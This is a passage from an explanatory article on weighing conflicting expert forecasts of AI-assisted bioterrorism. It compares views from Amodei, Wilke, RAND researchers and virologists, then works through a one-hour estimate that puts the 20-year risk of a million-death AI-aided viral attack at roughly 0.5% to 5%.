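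The experts also disagree about timing. Kaelber's evidence that small teams are becoming more capable is that about half of the proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2025, up from about one in a thousand in 2022. He considers designing these proteins similar to altering a virus, but a working virus has to do much more than bind to one target, so the same improvement may not carry over. Wilke's "few decades" is also hard to defend, because it depends on a forecast of AI progress, and experts recently expected AI's progress on virology tests to take years longer than it did.

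Amodei wants companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Kaelber doubts this would do much to reduce biological threats, since he thinks specialised design tools matter more than chatbots. His argument weakens as AI agents become able to run those tools for less skilled people.

None of the eight people in the table is primarily an expert on terrorism, yet Amodei and Balloux both rely on assumptions about what attackers want. Balloux's point that biological weapons are hard to aim should matter much more to a group with territory or supporters to protect than to someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. Records of failed plots are too patchy to settle the question, so readers should leave it open rather than side with the more famous speaker.

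Researchers at RAND also differ, so readers can't rely on the institution's name to decide which assessment to believe. Brent and McKelvey thought the chatbots of 2024 already gave dangerous guidance, while Guerra said in 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which could mean most of the dangerous thresholds or only the most dangerous ones. On either reading, chatbots might already give useful guidance but not yet have more serious abilities.

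Virologists also disagree about Anthropic's five cases. Andersen saw basic research in many of them, while Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park*, wrote that the only reason to do the work in one case today was "to threaten or do harm". Both know far more virology than most readers, so their credentials don't help much in choosing between them. Both also have a stake in the argument, since Andersen works in a field that new restrictions could affect and Wain-Hobson has written weekly essays against risky virology since January 2024. The most useful answer came from the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, whom Wain-Hobson quotes to criticise. Koblentz said nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme, and that he would look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding.

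In September 2026, Amodei announced a "Claude-led discovery" that he suspected could be a new gene-editing mechanism. Outside biologists called the finding interesting but early and incremental, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. This is a reason to get a second opinion when he describes what Claude can do in biology, though it isn't evidence about his forecasts of terrorism.

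### Checking one claim in an hour

Wilke is "quite confident" that people don't need to worry about an attack that kills millions, "at least not for another few decades". His claim is a good test case because he is well qualified and unusually definite.

1. Spend ten minutes finding the original statement and turning it into a question with a yes-or-no answer. Here it could be: "Will an attack using a virus that AI helped to design or alter kill more than a million people in the next 20 years?" Twenty years is a short reading of "a few decades". Including altered viruses goes a little beyond Wilke's wording, but the victims wouldn't care about the difference.

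2. Spend 15 minutes on the best opposing argument. Wilke was answering the economist Noah Smith, who in Noahpinion's *Here’s how we’re all going to die* gave AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 30% chance of causing "truly world-changing levels of destruction". Smith gave no deadline and said the figure was off the top of his head, so it is little help. Wilke's own example is a stronger challenge. He says COVID was close to ideal for causing deaths worldwide because many infections were mild, and doubts that an AI-designed virus could do more damage. But COVID killed many millions. The trade-off he describes is therefore a good argument against the end of civilisation and a poor one against a million deaths. For that, he has to rely on his view that designing such a virus is "virtually impossible".

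3. Spend ten minutes on expertise, interests and independence. Wilke has designed viruses computationally, so his view of the difficulty deserves considerable weight. His date deserves less, and he has no special knowledge of attackers. Jetelina and Dillavou's agreement on the trade-off adds little because it is the same argument.

4. Spend the remaining 25 minutes looking for estimates by people with track records, or at least with published reasoning, and adjust them to fit the question.

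A reader could start with the most accurate forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study for the lower end. Their median estimate was 0.10% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The upper end could come from the reviewers of Righetti's model, who thought AI that could coach lone attackers would add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. Righetti's range for deaths has a midpoint of about a million, so roughly half of these epidemics would be large enough to count.

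| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Starting yearly risk | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| After halving for the death toll | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| After halving again for accidents and attacks without AI | 0.025% | Not needed |
| Over 20 years | About 0.5% | About 5% |

The second halving is a guess. The lower end also assumes that better AI never raises the risk, while the upper end assumes that AI can coach attackers well from the first year but leaves out state attackers. Using Righetti's own estimates instead of his reviewers' would give about 9%. The range of 0.5% to 5% isn't a statistical interval, but it is more useful than saying that experts disagree.

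The range supports Wilke's view that such an attack is unlikely, but not his conclusion that nobody needs to worry. Even a 0.5% chance of a million deaths amounts to 5,000 expected deaths.

Homeland Security Newswire lists new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA among recent developments. If sellers follow the rules, that is a reason to lower the estimate a little. Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models could justify a larger change. If several times as many novices succeeded with LLMs as without them, the upper end of the range would look much more plausible than the lower end.
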